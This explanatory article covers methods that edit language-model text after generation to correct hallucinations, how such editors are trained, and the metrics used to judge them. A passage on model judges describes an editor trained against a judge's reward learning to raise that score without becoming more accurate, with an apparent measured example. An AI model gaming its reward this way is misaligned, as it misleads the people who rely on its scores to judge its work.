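# Correcting language model hallucinations after generation: editors trained to undo corrupted text, and how far their corrections generalise

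## What is post-hoc editing of hallucinations?

Post-hoc editing means correcting a language model's text after the model has written it, without changing the model. For example, on 15 September 2026 the chatbot DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as the British prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. A news report of the handover contradicts this answer, and the correction is to replace Starmer's name with Burnham's and leave the rest unchanged. The fact-checking organisation Full Fact found the error in a ten-week test of five chatbots, which the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber described in *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*.

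A person can make that repair in seconds, but researchers want a machine to make it on any text and at little cost. The generator is the language model whose text needs correcting. The editor is a model that takes this text, usually with evidence, and returns a corrected version. The evidence consists of passages, from a search engine or the user, that the editor checks the text against.

### What counts as a hallucination

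A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or that the available evidence does not support. A statement can agree with a particular source and still be false, or be true without support from that source. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers test hallucination detectors, uses "faithfulness" for agreement with a supplied or retrieved source and "factuality" for agreement with the state of the world at a given time.

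Several chatbots in Full Fact's test said the weekly allowance for asylum seekers in Britain was £8.86, but that rate had been replaced by £9.95 in June 2025. If a user had supplied a leaflet from early 2025 and asked for a summary, £8.86 would have been faithful to the leaflet but out of date. A summary that gave £9.95 would have been unfaithful to the leaflet, and an editor with only the leaflet would have replaced the correct figure with the outdated one. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the date, as with the answer naming Starmer, which was correct until July.

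Often the evidence neither supports nor contradicts a statement. In *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) count such statements as hallucinations too. One example is a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi singing to his family in his free time, which may well be true. In practice, they treat the web documents that a search algorithm ranks as most relevant as "world knowledge", so a true statement that nobody has documented counts as an error.

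Mishra and colleagues distinguish six kinds of hallucination, which call for different edits. Replacing a phrase can correct a wrong entity, as when a model gives Messi's birthday as 12 June instead of 24 June, or a wrong relation, as when it writes that Messi acquired his club when in fact the club acquired him. The other four kinds are sentences that are false as a whole, inventions (a "famous airplane kick"), subjective judgements and unverifiable claims. The editor usually has to delete or flag these. Twenty students annotated 600 responses from ChatGPT and two Llama 2 chat models for the study, and 48.3% of the errors they found were entity errors. This suggests that replacing a phrase can fix roughly half of hallucinations, though the models date from 2023 and the share may have changed since.

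Mishra and colleagues leave errors of arithmetic and logic out of scope, but Full Fact's test produced one. On 4 August, Google's Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. It had subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, so its answer wrongly included the arrivals of 1 August. An editor that retrieves the official half-year total can overwrite the number, but one that retrieves the same two figures as Gemini would have to detect the error and redo the calculation.

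### How often current models err

Current models still get a sizeable share of hard factual questions wrong when they answer from memory. In autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released that September, had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and business. It answered 68% of the questions correctly. Its net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) was 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 10%.

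Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", and the name can mislead. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The rate therefore measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have admitted ignorance. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%. The figures above imply a rate of around two thirds for Fable 5.1, although it got more questions right than any other model. Much of the difference comes from how willing each model is to answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same release describes this effect in Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more correct and more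 incorrect answers.

Developers' own figures look better but are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement of September 2026 lists a rate of 4.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark, against 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that the two numbers fell to 2% and 9.4% within hours of publication and then went back up. Two Stanford researchers told her that OpenAI had not disclosed the number of test items. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra also made substantially fewer errors than Sol on a different test, which used conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. OpenAI warns that error rates on such conversations are far higher than in ordinary use. Astra does seem to hallucinate less than Sol, but it is much less clear how often a typical answer contains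 a falsehood.

When generated text contains fewer errors, an editor has less to correct but more chances to introduce errors into text that was already right.

### Find, retrieve, revise

Most post-hoc editing systems find what needs checking, retrieve evidence about it, and revise the text accordingly. For example, an answer might give Messi's date of birth as 12 June 1987 in one sentence and praise his airplane kick in another.

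*PURR* (Chen, Pasupat and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which a language model first writes search queries that should together cover every piece of information that needs verifying. For the Messi answer, these might be "When was Lionel Messi born?" and "What is Messi's airplane kick?" A search engine then returns pages, and a passage extractor picks the most relevant snippet for each query. The editor receives the original text, the queries and the snippets, and writes a new version, which may be identical to the original if nothing needs changing. A good editor would change 12 to 24 and, since the evidence doesn't mention the kick, delete the second sentence or mark it as unverified.

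Other systems divide the work differently. Mishra and colleagues' system gives the retriever the whole answer, along with the user's question if there is one, instead of separate queries. Its editing model then finds and revises errors in one step, labelling each error with its type. RARR, which prompts a very large language model to do the editing, takes the snippets one by one and checks each for a contradiction before changing anything.

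Later steps usually don't correct a mistake made in an earlier one. If no query covers a claim, the claim may never be checked against evidence. If the search returns an old page on asylum support, an editor that follows the evidence exactly will write the outdated figure of £8.86. This is why researchers distinguish attribution, the degree to which the evidence supports a text, from truth. An editor can directly make a text agree with the evidence, but the text will be true only to the extent that the evidence is accurate.

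### Four places to intervene

Editing the text is one of four ways to deal with a false answer such as the prime-minister error. A developer can search for evidence on the user's question and put the results in the prompt, so that the model has information about Burnham when it answers. An editor can correct the answer afterwards. Someone with access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can change a few of them so that the model itself produces Burnham's name. Or the developer can retrain the model on newer or better data.

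Supplying evidence before generation greatly reduces hallucinations but does not eliminate them. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports on HalluHard, an early 2026 benchmark of three-turn conversations about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and programming. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in the test and since superseded, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. On the research questions, search cut the rate of faulty references from 38.6% to 7%. The rate of claims unsupported by their cited source fell by a smaller proportion, from 83.9% to 29.5%. A generator can therefore find the right page and still misreport it. An editor can help correct these errors by comparing the finished claim with the page.

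Changes to the weights, whether by a targeted edit or by retraining, affect every later answer, possibly including answers that nobody meant to alter. They also require access that users of commercial models do not have. A text edit changes only one document and needs no access to the generator, so the same editor can work on text from any source, which Chen and colleagues call a notable advantage. But the generator remains just as likely to give Starmer's name to the next person who asks.

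Timing also affects the choice somewhat. Belikova and Rykov point out that when several models work together, one model's false output can enter a shared memory or pass to other models as input, spreading the error. Editing the text does the most good before that happens, because afterwards someone would have to trace and correct every text that drew on the false output.

### Denoising

One way to create training examples for an editor is to insert errors into correct text. This is a form of denoising, which means training a model to recover clean data from a deliberately corrupted version.

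The idea of training a network to undo corruption is older than large language models. In 2008, Pascal Vincent and colleagues introduced denoising autoencoders. They set a random portion of an image's pixels to zero and trained a neural network to reconstruct the whole image, which forced it to learn how the parts of an image depend on one another. In 2019, Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook applied a similar method to language with BART. They deleted words, replaced stretches of text with a single blank and shuffled sentences, then trained the model to output the original passage. Both groups used reconstruction chiefly to teach the network things that would be useful for other tasks, whereas an editor's actual task is to recover the clean text.

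Ordinary denoising trains a model to assign high probability, *P*(*y* | *x*), to the clean text *y* when given its corrupted version *x*. This works when the damage is visible and the surrounding text hints at what is missing, as with a blank or a jumbled paragraph. Factual errors are harder to correct this way. If Messi's birthday is changed from "24 June" to "12 June", the sentence reads just as smoothly, and nothing else in it favours either date. The model's own memory of Messi may not help, because faulty memory is what the editor is meant to correct. Chen and colleagues therefore add the evidence, *E*, to the input and train the editor to maximise *P*(*y* | *x*, *E*), so that it can learn to look for the right date in the evidence.

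Denoising suits this task because correct text is plentiful, while pairs of a wrong text and its correction are scarce. To make a pair by hand, somebody has to take a generator's output, search for evidence on each claim and rewrite whatever is wrong. Mishra and colleagues paid $3.50 for each annotated response, which took a trained student about ten minutes. Corrupting a correct text is far easier than correcting a wrong one, since the right answer is known from the start. Chen and colleagues had a language model produce the training examples for their editor, PURR, at roughly four cents each.

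### Two questions of generalisation

These examples contain planted errors, but in practice editors must repair natural ones, which a generator makes in ordinary use. An editor trained on planted errors may not repair natural ones as well. A planted error reflects a person's or a model's assumptions about what mistakes look like, and it tends to sit in a passage that is otherwise correct and for which good evidence is already available. A natural error may come with several others that depend on it, or concern something that no search will find. Belikova and Rykov argue that a hallucination detector's score describes the detector and the benchmark together, and that scores from two benchmarks are comparable only if their errors, labels and metrics are sufficiently alike. The same is probably true of editors.

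Editing an answer after generation does not change the model that generated it. Full Fact put the same 22 questions to its five chatbots every day. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models gave the right year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. Correcting one day's answer would not make the next day's more accurate. Editing alone therefore cannot reduce how often the generator, with no editor attached, makes false statements on new prompts. Training the generator on the corrected texts might, but it could also learn the particular facts in those texts without becoming any more accurate about the rest.

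## How can one tell whether an edit improved a text?

A good edit makes a text agree with the evidence and leaves the rest unchanged. In *RARR*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) proposed scoring these separately, as attribution and preservation. Chen and colleagues used the same scores for PURR.

### Attribution and preservation

To measure attribution by hand, annotators go through the edited text sentence by sentence and decide whether at least one evidence passage fully supports each. The score is the share of sentences that pass. The automated version replaces the annotators with an entailment model, which estimates the probability that one piece of text follows from another. If *y* is the edited text, *A* the set of evidence passages (at most five) and NLI(*e*, *s*) the probability that sentence *s* follows from passage *e*, then

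attribution = average over sentences *s* in *y* of [ max over passages *e* in *A* of NLI(*e*, *s*) ]

Each sentence thus gets the score of whichever passage supports it best.

Preservation uses the Levenshtein distance, Lev(*x*, *y*), which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the original text *x* into *y*:

preservation = max(1 − Lev(*x*, *y*) / length(*x*), 0)

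An unchanged text scores 1 and a complete rewrite scores 0.

Neither score is enough alone. An editor could throw the text away and paste in any retrieved document, which would earn full attribution because the document supports itself. An editor that never changed anything would earn full preservation. Gao and colleagues therefore combine the two in a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two numbers:

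F1_AP = 2 × attribution × preservation / (attribution + preservation)

In a hypothetical example, the text is "Lionel Messi was born on 12 June 1987. His airplane kick is famous.", which has 67 characters. The evidence gives the date as 24 June and doesn't mention the kick. The entailment model returns exactly 1 for a supported sentence and 0 for any other.

| Edit | Attribution | Preservation | F1_AP |
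|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Correct the date | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Correct the date, delete the kick | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Paste in a long document | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The third edit is the best one, but it scores only slightly higher than the others because preservation counts the characters of an invented sentence like any others. If the sentence about the kick had been ten characters longer, the editor would have scored higher by leaving it in. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the metric heavily penalises large changes, even when a text is wrong throughout and needs them.

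Edit distance also misses some damage, so annotators judged whether each edit kept the intent of the original. They had to ignore factual differences. For example, two passages about the funding of Britain's National Health Service counted as very similar although one gave its budget as £176.5bn and the other as £118bn. An edit that doesn't completely keep the intent gets a preservation score of zero.

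EFEC, an older editor trained on Wikipedia passages, often reduces a whole answer to one sentence. Adding the judgement of intent to edit distance lowered its preservation score on answers to Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, from 39.1 to 10.4. The automated scores correlate fairly well with the human ones (0.74 for attribution and 0.62 for preservation), though the entailment model tends to accept some sentences that annotators reject.

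### The score for doing nothing

On the Natural Questions answers, PURR raised automated attribution from 44.8 to 59.8 (out of 100) with a preservation of 91.0. This gives

F1_AP = 2 × 59.8 × 91.0 / (59.8 + 91.0) ≈ 72.2

Chen and colleagues compare this with 67.2 for RARR and 48.5 for EFEC. They don't list a score for leaving the answers alone, but simple arithmetic supplies it. Attribution would stay at 44.8 and preservation would be 100:

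F1_AP = 2 × 44.8 × 100 / (44.8 + 100) ≈ 61.9

An editor that did nothing would score 61.9, beating EFEC by 13 points and coming within about five of RARR. PURR's score of 72.2 is only about ten points higher than that of the unedited text. EFEC could not have reached 61.9, because its preservation score of 39.6 would have limited it to 56.7 even with perfect attribution. The same calculation on Gao and colleagues' human scores gives 52.3 for the unedited answers and 57.0 for RARR.

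Leaving a text unedited scores much worse when the evidence supports little of it. On a set of dialogue answers with a starting attribution of 16.8, the unedited text would score 28.8, while all three editors score above 40. At a starting attribution of 90, the unedited text would score 94.7. When Gao and colleagues edited 30 Natural Questions answers by hand until the evidence supported everything, they kept 88% of the text, which gives a score of 93.6. As generators improve, a high F1_AP therefore becomes weaker evidence of a good editor unless the unedited text's score is reported with it.

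An average can also hide the texts that an editor made worse, so Chen and colleagues classify individual edits too. A good edit raises attribution by more than 0.3 and has a preservation score above 0.7. A bad edit lowers attribution by more than 0.1, and is called unnecessary if the original text's attribution was above 0.9. An edit with a preservation score below 0.5 is classed as huge. An editor that changes nothing rightly gets no good edits under this scheme. But the scheme probably understates over-editing, because needlessly rewording a correct sentence doesn't count as unnecessary if attribution stays the same.

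### Comparison with a reference

F1_AP doesn't require a reference, which is a version of the text known to be correct. Other metrics compare the edit with a reference, which already exists when the errors were planted in a correct text but not when they occurred naturally.

ROUGE-2 measures how many pairs of neighbouring words the edited text shares with the reference. This is a weak test of factual correction, because a wrong text usually shares most of its word pairs with the right one. "Lionel Messi was born on 12 June 1987" has seven such pairs, and five of them also occur in the correct sentence.

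SARI, which researchers developed to evaluate text simplification, looks at the input as well. It checks which sequences of one to four words the editor added, kept and deleted, and whether the reference does the same. Hugging Face's *Metric Card for SARI* gives the formula as

SARI = (F1_add + F1_keep + P_del) / 3

F1_add combines precision, the share of the editor's additions that the reference also makes, with recall, the share of the reference's additions that the editor makes. F1_keep does the same for the text the editor keeps. P_del is the share of the editor's deletions that the reference also makes.

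In *CECOR*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored a baseline that returns every claim unchanged. Part of their test used correct claims from HOVER with errors planted in them. Checking a HOVER claim takes several pieces of Wikipedia evidence. They also had three language models judge the results on a scale from 0 to 1.

| System on HOVER | SARI | ROUGE-2 | Model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged text | 62.95 | 0.83 | 0.03–0.09 |
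| VENCE, an earlier editor | 52.77 | 0.80 | 0.10–0.11 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted without examples | 52.16 | 0.72 | 0.75–0.85 |
| CECoR, smallest version | 76.76 | 0.87 | 0.43–0.68 |

The unchanged text scored higher on SARI than all eight outside systems in the comparison, including GPT-4o-mini, whose corrections the judges mostly liked. Only the CECoR editors scored higher than the unchanged text.

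Much of this comes from a convention about dividing by zero. The 62.95 is the mean of three scores: 84.62 for keeping, 4.22 for adding and 100 for deleting. An editor that deletes nothing has a deletion precision of 0/0, which the scoring evidently treated as perfect. Other software treats it as zero. In the Hugging Face thread *Differences between this metric and SARI from the EASSE library*, a user reports that the same unchanged sentence scored 55.2 with one program and 21.9 with another, and a reply attributes the difference mainly to this choice. The text simplification paper *GRS* (2022) gives its unchanged baseline a deletion score of 0 and a SARI of 12.24. If deletion were scored as zero, Zhu and colleagues' baseline would fall from 62.95 to 29.6, although the other systems would also lose points wherever they deleted nothing.

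SARI can still be misleading even with the zero convention. *Revisiting non-English Text Simplification* (2023) includes a baseline that cuts off the last 20% of the words, and this baseline earns high scores because it balances keeping and deleting.

A more informative approach is to measure separately whether the editor found the error and whether it wrote the right replacement. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) does this using sentences that people corrected by hand. Its first metric compares which words the editor and the human left in place. The second measures how well the words the editor added match those the human added. An editor that changes nothing scores zero on the second metric whenever the correction requires a new name or number.

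### Counting supported facts

The main purpose of Min and colleagues' work was to score generators. In Gao and colleagues' human evaluation, one unsupported detail costs a sentence all its credit, yet 40% of the sentences that ChatGPT wrote for Min and colleagues contained both supported and unsupported information. They therefore break a text into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and calculate

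*f*(*y*) = atomic facts in *y* that the source supports / all atomic facts in *y*

The FActScore of a model is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts it answers. In 2023, ChatGPT scored 58.3% on biographies that annotators checked against Wikipedia. The measure assumes that each fact is clearly either supported or unsupported, that the source contains no contradictions, and that all facts matter equally, so a wrong nationality lowers the score as much as a wrong middle name.

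FActScore's biggest weakness for judging edits is that it does not account for what a text leaves out. An editor could cut a biography down to its one safest sentence and score 100%. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the number of facts alongside the score, which would reveal such cuts. Belikova and Rykov add that the way a program splits a text into facts determines the score's denominator, so scores from different splitting methods are not interchangeable.

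Checking by hand cost $4 per biography, and Min and colleagues built automated evaluators that came within two percentage points of the human averages. But an evaluator can get the average right while misjudging many individual facts, if its errors cancel out. ChatGPT with retrieved passages was the best of their evaluators at judging individual facts, yet it overestimated two of the three models' scores by five to seven points because it mostly erred by accepting unsupported facts. A weaker evaluator that erred in both directions came closer to the human average. Such an evaluator is fine for ranking generators, but an edit often changes a single fact, and assessing that edit requires a correct judgment of that fact.

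### Language models as judges

Zhu and colleagues used model judges because a judge can accept a correct edit whose wording differs from the reference. The low scores for unchanged text suggest that the judges detect uncorrected errors.

Language models used as judges can be inconsistent and biased. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of items when given them again, even at temperature 0, which should remove most of the randomness from its output. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that changing the judge can change the scores even when the responses stay the same. The order and length of the answers affected stronger judges less, but still affected them. Asking one judge repeatedly helped little when its errors were correlated. A preference for long answers would be a problem in this field because the right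 correction is often a deletion.

Judges can also be too lenient about evidence. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a judge checked whether cited sources supported claims, and it agreed with a human on 80% of cases. In seven of the nine disagreements, the judge had accepted a source that covered a similar topic but did not support the claim.

The most serious problem arises when the same model supplies both the training reward and the final grade. In reinforcement learning, an editor tries corrections, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. If the reward comes from a judge model, the editor may learn to make edits that raise the score without improving accuracy, and a final grade from the same model will not reveal this.

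Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini in both roles. On HOVER, reinforcement learning raised the score of their one-billion-parameter Llama editor from 0.34 to 0.62 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The score rose only from 0.55 to 0.62 with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, and fell slightly, from 0.60 to 0.58, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so most of the apparent gain disappears under outside judges. A three-billion-parameter version improved under all three judges, but again by far the most under GPT-4o-mini.

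On other tasks, changing the judge has had mixed effects on the measured gain. In *Autorubric* (2026), the gain was 0.039 under the judge that had supplied the reward and 0.023 under an independent one, although the second judge graded newly generated responses, which may explain part of the difference. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, the gain was larger under a judge from another company (0.129 against 0.069), but the comparison covered only 12 tasks. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) trained Qwen models against GPT-5.4, and when two other judges rescored them, the scores changed but the ranking of the methods stayed the same. Using the same judge for training and evaluation seems to distort the size of an improvement more often than it reverses a ranking. An editor's gain seems credible only if it also appears under a judge that played no part in the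 training.

### Attribution without truth

Even a flawless judge of attribution would establish only that a text agrees with the evidence, so F1_AP cannot show whether the text is true. Gao and colleagues give the example of a generated claim that California, not Georgia, produces the most peaches. When they used the claim itself as a search query, they found an article that agreed with it. When they asked neutrally which state produces the most peaches, they found a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California. The neutral question led to a larger edit and so to a lower F1_AP, although Gao and colleagues considered its evidence more up to date. The newer article may well have been wrong, since US Department of Agriculture statistics have long put California far ahead.

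The attribution formula makes this worse when sources conflict, because it scores each sentence by the passage that supports it best. If a search on the asylum allowance returns one page with the outdated £8.86 and another with £9.95, a sentence giving either figure gets a full attribution score. Gao and colleagues chose this permissive rule deliberately and note that some applications would need a stricter rule that no source may contradict the text.

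A statement can also be true even if the evidence used to check it doesn't mention it. Min and colleagues took 30 of ChatGPT's statements about little-known people, none of them supported by Wikipedia, and searched the rest of the web. They found support for three, including a statement that the campaigner Hibo Wardere had published a memoir. An editor that deleted this statement for lack of evidence would have raised the text's FActScore, even though the statement was true.

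A more direct way to test for truth is to use questions with known answers. Gao and colleagues gave the language model PaLM a question together with the edited text, had it extract a short answer, and compared this with the correct one. On Natural Questions, RARR's edits improved accuracy by roughly 5%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, every editor they tested raised attribution but made the final answers less accurate, by up to 2.6%.

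## How does a prompted language model check and revise a text?

A large language model can edit text without any training for the task if its prompt contains a few worked examples. Gao and colleagues built RARR this way in 2022. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, writes the search questions, compares the text with the evidence and makes the edits. An ordinary web search retrieves the evidence, and a small model ranks the results.

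### RARR step by step

One worked example in RARR's prompts uses a passage about the nose that contains four claims: the nose switches back and forth between nostrils, it switches about every 45 minutes during sleep, the switching prevents a buildup of mucus, and it is called the nasal cycle.

PaLM first writes the search questions. The example has four, which ask whether the nose switches between nostrils, how often, why, and what the nasal cycle is. RARR samples questions three times and pools them to cover more of the passage. Gao and colleagues found that the questions fully covered more than 80% of the 40 passages they inspected.

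Google Search then returns five pages for each question. RARR slides a window of four sentences across each page to collect candidate snippets, and the ranking model picks the most relevant one. In the example, the snippet on how often the nostrils switch gives an average of about two hours and cites a small 2016 study in the journal *PLOS One*.

RARR then checks whether the passage agrees with the snippet. PaLM receives both texts and the question, and writes out the answer that each text implies. The passage implies 45 minutes and the snippet implies two hours, so they disagree. If the answers had matched, RARR would have left the passage unchanged and moved on to the next snippet.

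PaLM edits the passage only if the passage and the snippet disagree. It first identifies the wrong words, "45 minutes", which helps keep the rest of the passage intact, and then rewrites the passage with "2 hours" in their place. This edit takes seven single-character changes in a passage of 170 characters. RARR rejects any edit of more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the text, because edits that large tend to copy the evidence and lose the original. It then compares each remaining snippet in turn with the latest version of the passage.

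Even this demonstration is slightly off. The snippet gives a general average and doesn't mention sleep, but the corrected sentence is still about sleep.

Finally, RARR attaches an attribution report, a list of at most five snippets that a reader can check. It chooses the set *A* that best covers the questions:

coverage(*A*) = sum over questions *q* of [ max over snippets *e* in *A* of relevance(*q*, *e*) ]

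With four questions and one snippet each, all the snippets fit. But even this short passage takes at least eight calls to PaLM: three to write questions, four to check agreement and one to edit.

### How well RARR worked

Gao and colleagues tested RARR on 150 passages in each of three settings. PaLM wrote answers to Natural Questions and chains of reasoning for StrategyQA, while LaMDA, a Google dialogue model, wrote replies in conversations from the QReCC dataset. Human annotators rated the results.

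| Passages | Attribution before | Attribution after | Intent fully preserved | F1_AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, Natural Questions | 35.4 | 43.4 | 90.0% | 57.0 |
| PaLM, StrategyQA | 24.5 | 31.5 | 92.6% | 45.9 |
| LaMDA, QReCC | 13.2 | 28.3 | 95.6% | 41.5 |

RARR rarely changed what a passage was trying to convey, and it made no edit in 90% of cases where a Natural Questions answer already had an attribution above 0.9. But after editing, more than half of the sentences in the Natural Questions answers still lacked support from the evidence. Careful editing by hand reached an F1_AP of 93.6, so RARR achieved only a small part of the possible improvement.

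Much of the shortfall seems to come from the search. RARR found good evidence about distinct things such as a film or a person, but struggled with general statements such as "Video games require electricity", which people rarely write down. It also tends to keep a claim that it can't support instead of deleting it. On news summaries, automated attribution fell from 18.3 to 16.9. The summaries often mention little-known people, and a search may find someone else with the same name. On ELI5, a set of long explanations, attribution barely changed (18.5 to 18.9). Some of those answers rest on a false premise and need a complete rewrite, which the limit on edit size prevents.

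The wording of the search queries also affects the scores. Gao and colleagues tried using each sentence of the passage as a query, which did almost as well as written questions on Natural Questions (an automated F1_AP of 67.8 against 68.1). But PaLM's answers often resemble Wikipedia, so searching with a sentence from an answer can easily turn up a similar sentence there. With Wikipedia excluded from the search results, sentences scored 60.3 and questions 64.3.

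Removing the agreement check forces PaLM to revise the passage after every snippet. One passage attributed the arrival of crown-of-thorns starfish on the Great Barrier Reef to ocean currents. The snippet described ballast water from ships as a major route for invasive marine species in general, and without the check PaLM changed "ocean currents" to "ballast water". On Natural Questions, removing the check lowered preservation from 89.6 to 82.6 and attribution from 54.9 to 50.6, so the extra edits also left the text less well supported. On StrategyQA, removing it lowered preservation but raised attribution slightly, and F1_AP stayed at 60.0.

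RARR also needed a very large editor. Attribution on Natural Questions rose by 8.7 points when a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM wrote the questions and the full model did the editing, but by only 4.0 points when the smaller model did both. Chen and colleagues report that RARR ran on dozens of Google's specialised AI chips and took about 40 seconds to edit one statement. Their own small editor took about two seconds on a single graphics card, and this difference was their main argument for training a small editor.

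### FactCorrector

RARR handles one snippet at a time, so it can't weigh conflicting snippets against each other. If two snippets conflict, the edit based on the later one may overwrite the edit based on the earlier one. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026), presented at the ACL conference in July, describes a newer IBM system that assesses all the evidence before it rewrites anything.

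The system has a critic that finds faulty claims and a second model that rewrites the text. The critic is an existing program called FactReasoner. It splits the text into single claims, replaces pronouns with names so that each claim makes sense alone, and retrieves up to three search results per claim. A language model then judges whether each result supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither, and gives a probability for that judgement. The program also relates the results to one another.

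These judgements form a graph, with claims and passages as points and relations of support or contradiction as lines. Each claim starts with a 0.5 probability of being true, and each passage from a reliable source starts with 0.99. The program then calculates how probable each claim is given everything connected to it.

Suppose one reliable passage contradicts the claim about 45 minutes, and the model is 90% sure of the contradiction. In a simple version of the calculation, the case in which claim and passage are both true gets a weight of 0.1, and every other case gets 0.9:

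weight(claim true) = 0.5 × (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) = 0.054

weight(claim false) = 0.5 × (0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.9) = 0.45

P(claim true) = 0.054 / (0.054 + 0.45) ≈ 0.11

FactCorrector labels a claim true if its probability is above 0.5, false if it is below 0.5, and unverified if it is exactly 0.5. If one passage contradicts a claim and an equally reliable passage supports it just as strongly, the probability is 0.5, the same as for a claim with no evidence.

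The rewriting model receives the original text, the false and unverified claims, and every passage connected to a false claim. It should correct the false claims and leave out the unverified ones, which RARR would usually keep. The critic then scores the new version by the share of its claims that the evidence supports. FactCorrector keeps a revision only if this share has risen, and repeats the process until the share reaches a set threshold or stops rising.

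### VELI5 and its corrections

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also built VELI5, a dataset of 17,522 questions with answers and corrections. The questions come from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of complicated things. Half of the answers are the ones Reddit users voted highest, and the other half are deliberately false answers that the researchers prompted a Mixtral model to write. FactCorrector produced the corrections.

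Carnerero-Cano and colleagues call these "ground-truth corrections", but when annotators checked 30 answers, they found that FactCorrector had properly corrected 67.4% of the wrong claims and preserved only 60.9% of the correct ones. Another 27.7% of the correct claims were lost altogether. The answers had on average 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 correct ones, so a typical revision repaired roughly 1.6 errors and lost 1.2 correct claims. An editor trained on this data could learn to discard correct information.

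The main test used 200 VELI5 answers and four language models. The table gives the average share of supported claims. The first two editors are single prompts: one includes no evidence, and the other includes search results for the user's question but not for individual claims.

| Editor | Llama 3.3 70B | Mixtral 8x22B | Granite 4.0 Small | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original answer) | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
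| Prompt without evidence | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Prompt with evidence on the question | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| FactCorrector | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

FactCorrector raised the share by 0.21 on average, but a plain request to correct the answer without evidence raised it by 0.17. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that the models had probably seen similar Reddit discussions in training. The deliberately false answers may also be easy to spot, since a model that has learned the usual explanation can restore it.

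The scoring also favours FactCorrector. FactReasoner, running on the same language model, served as both the critic and the final grader. FactCorrector discards any revision that lowers the critic's score, so it is unlikely to do badly on this measure.

A separate test used 100 true claims, each with one supporting passage and one containing misinformation. The right response was to change nothing. As judged by a DeepSeek model, FactCorrector kept the meaning of 87% of the claims when it ran on Mixtral, but only 60% on Llama. The prompt without evidence kept the meaning of only 17% to 37% across the four models.

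### Revising without outside evidence

The prompt without evidence also did worse on other kinds of text. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues report these results as relative gains, meaning the change in the share of supported claims divided by the average of the shares before and after revision. On biographies written by ChatGPT, FactCorrector with gpt-oss-120b gained 0.40, while the same model without evidence lost 0.28. On answers about history, where the evidence already supported about 89% of claims, gpt-oss-120b without evidence lost 0.49, equivalent to a fall from 89% to 54%. The other three models lost between 0 and 0.08. Some revisions added many new claims, each of which could be wrong, and this may explain the losses.

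Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, argues that the value of a revision depends on what information the second pass has that the first lacked. In Chain-of-Verification, a well-known method, a model writes questions about its own draft and answers them separately before revising. The answers then depend less on the draft's wording, but they still come from the same memory as the draft.

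A second pass can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured this in 29 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Asking a model to reconsider lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that test reading comprehension. On a set of arithmetic problems, accuracy fell in 10 of 28 tests. Zhang expresses the change in accuracy as

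change = (1 − accuracy) × recovery rate − accuracy × harm rate

where accuracy is the share of first answers that are right, the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that become right, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that become wrong.

Revision raises accuracy only if the recovery rate (the share of wrong answers corrected) divided by the harm rate (the share of right answers spoiled) is greater than accuracy / (1 − accuracy), where accuracy is measured before revision. A model that is right half the time needs a recovery rate higher than its harm rate, while a model that is right 90% of the time needs one more than nine times as high. Llama 3.1 70B initially got 89% of the BoolQ questions right, so it needed a ratio of about 8.4. It corrected 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled 5.4% of its right ones, a ratio of about 6.4, and its accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

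Zhang tested five wordings of the request on 11 models with BoolQ, and all five lowered mean accuracy. A neutral wording did the least damage, while more forceful requests to change the answer mostly produced more new errors.

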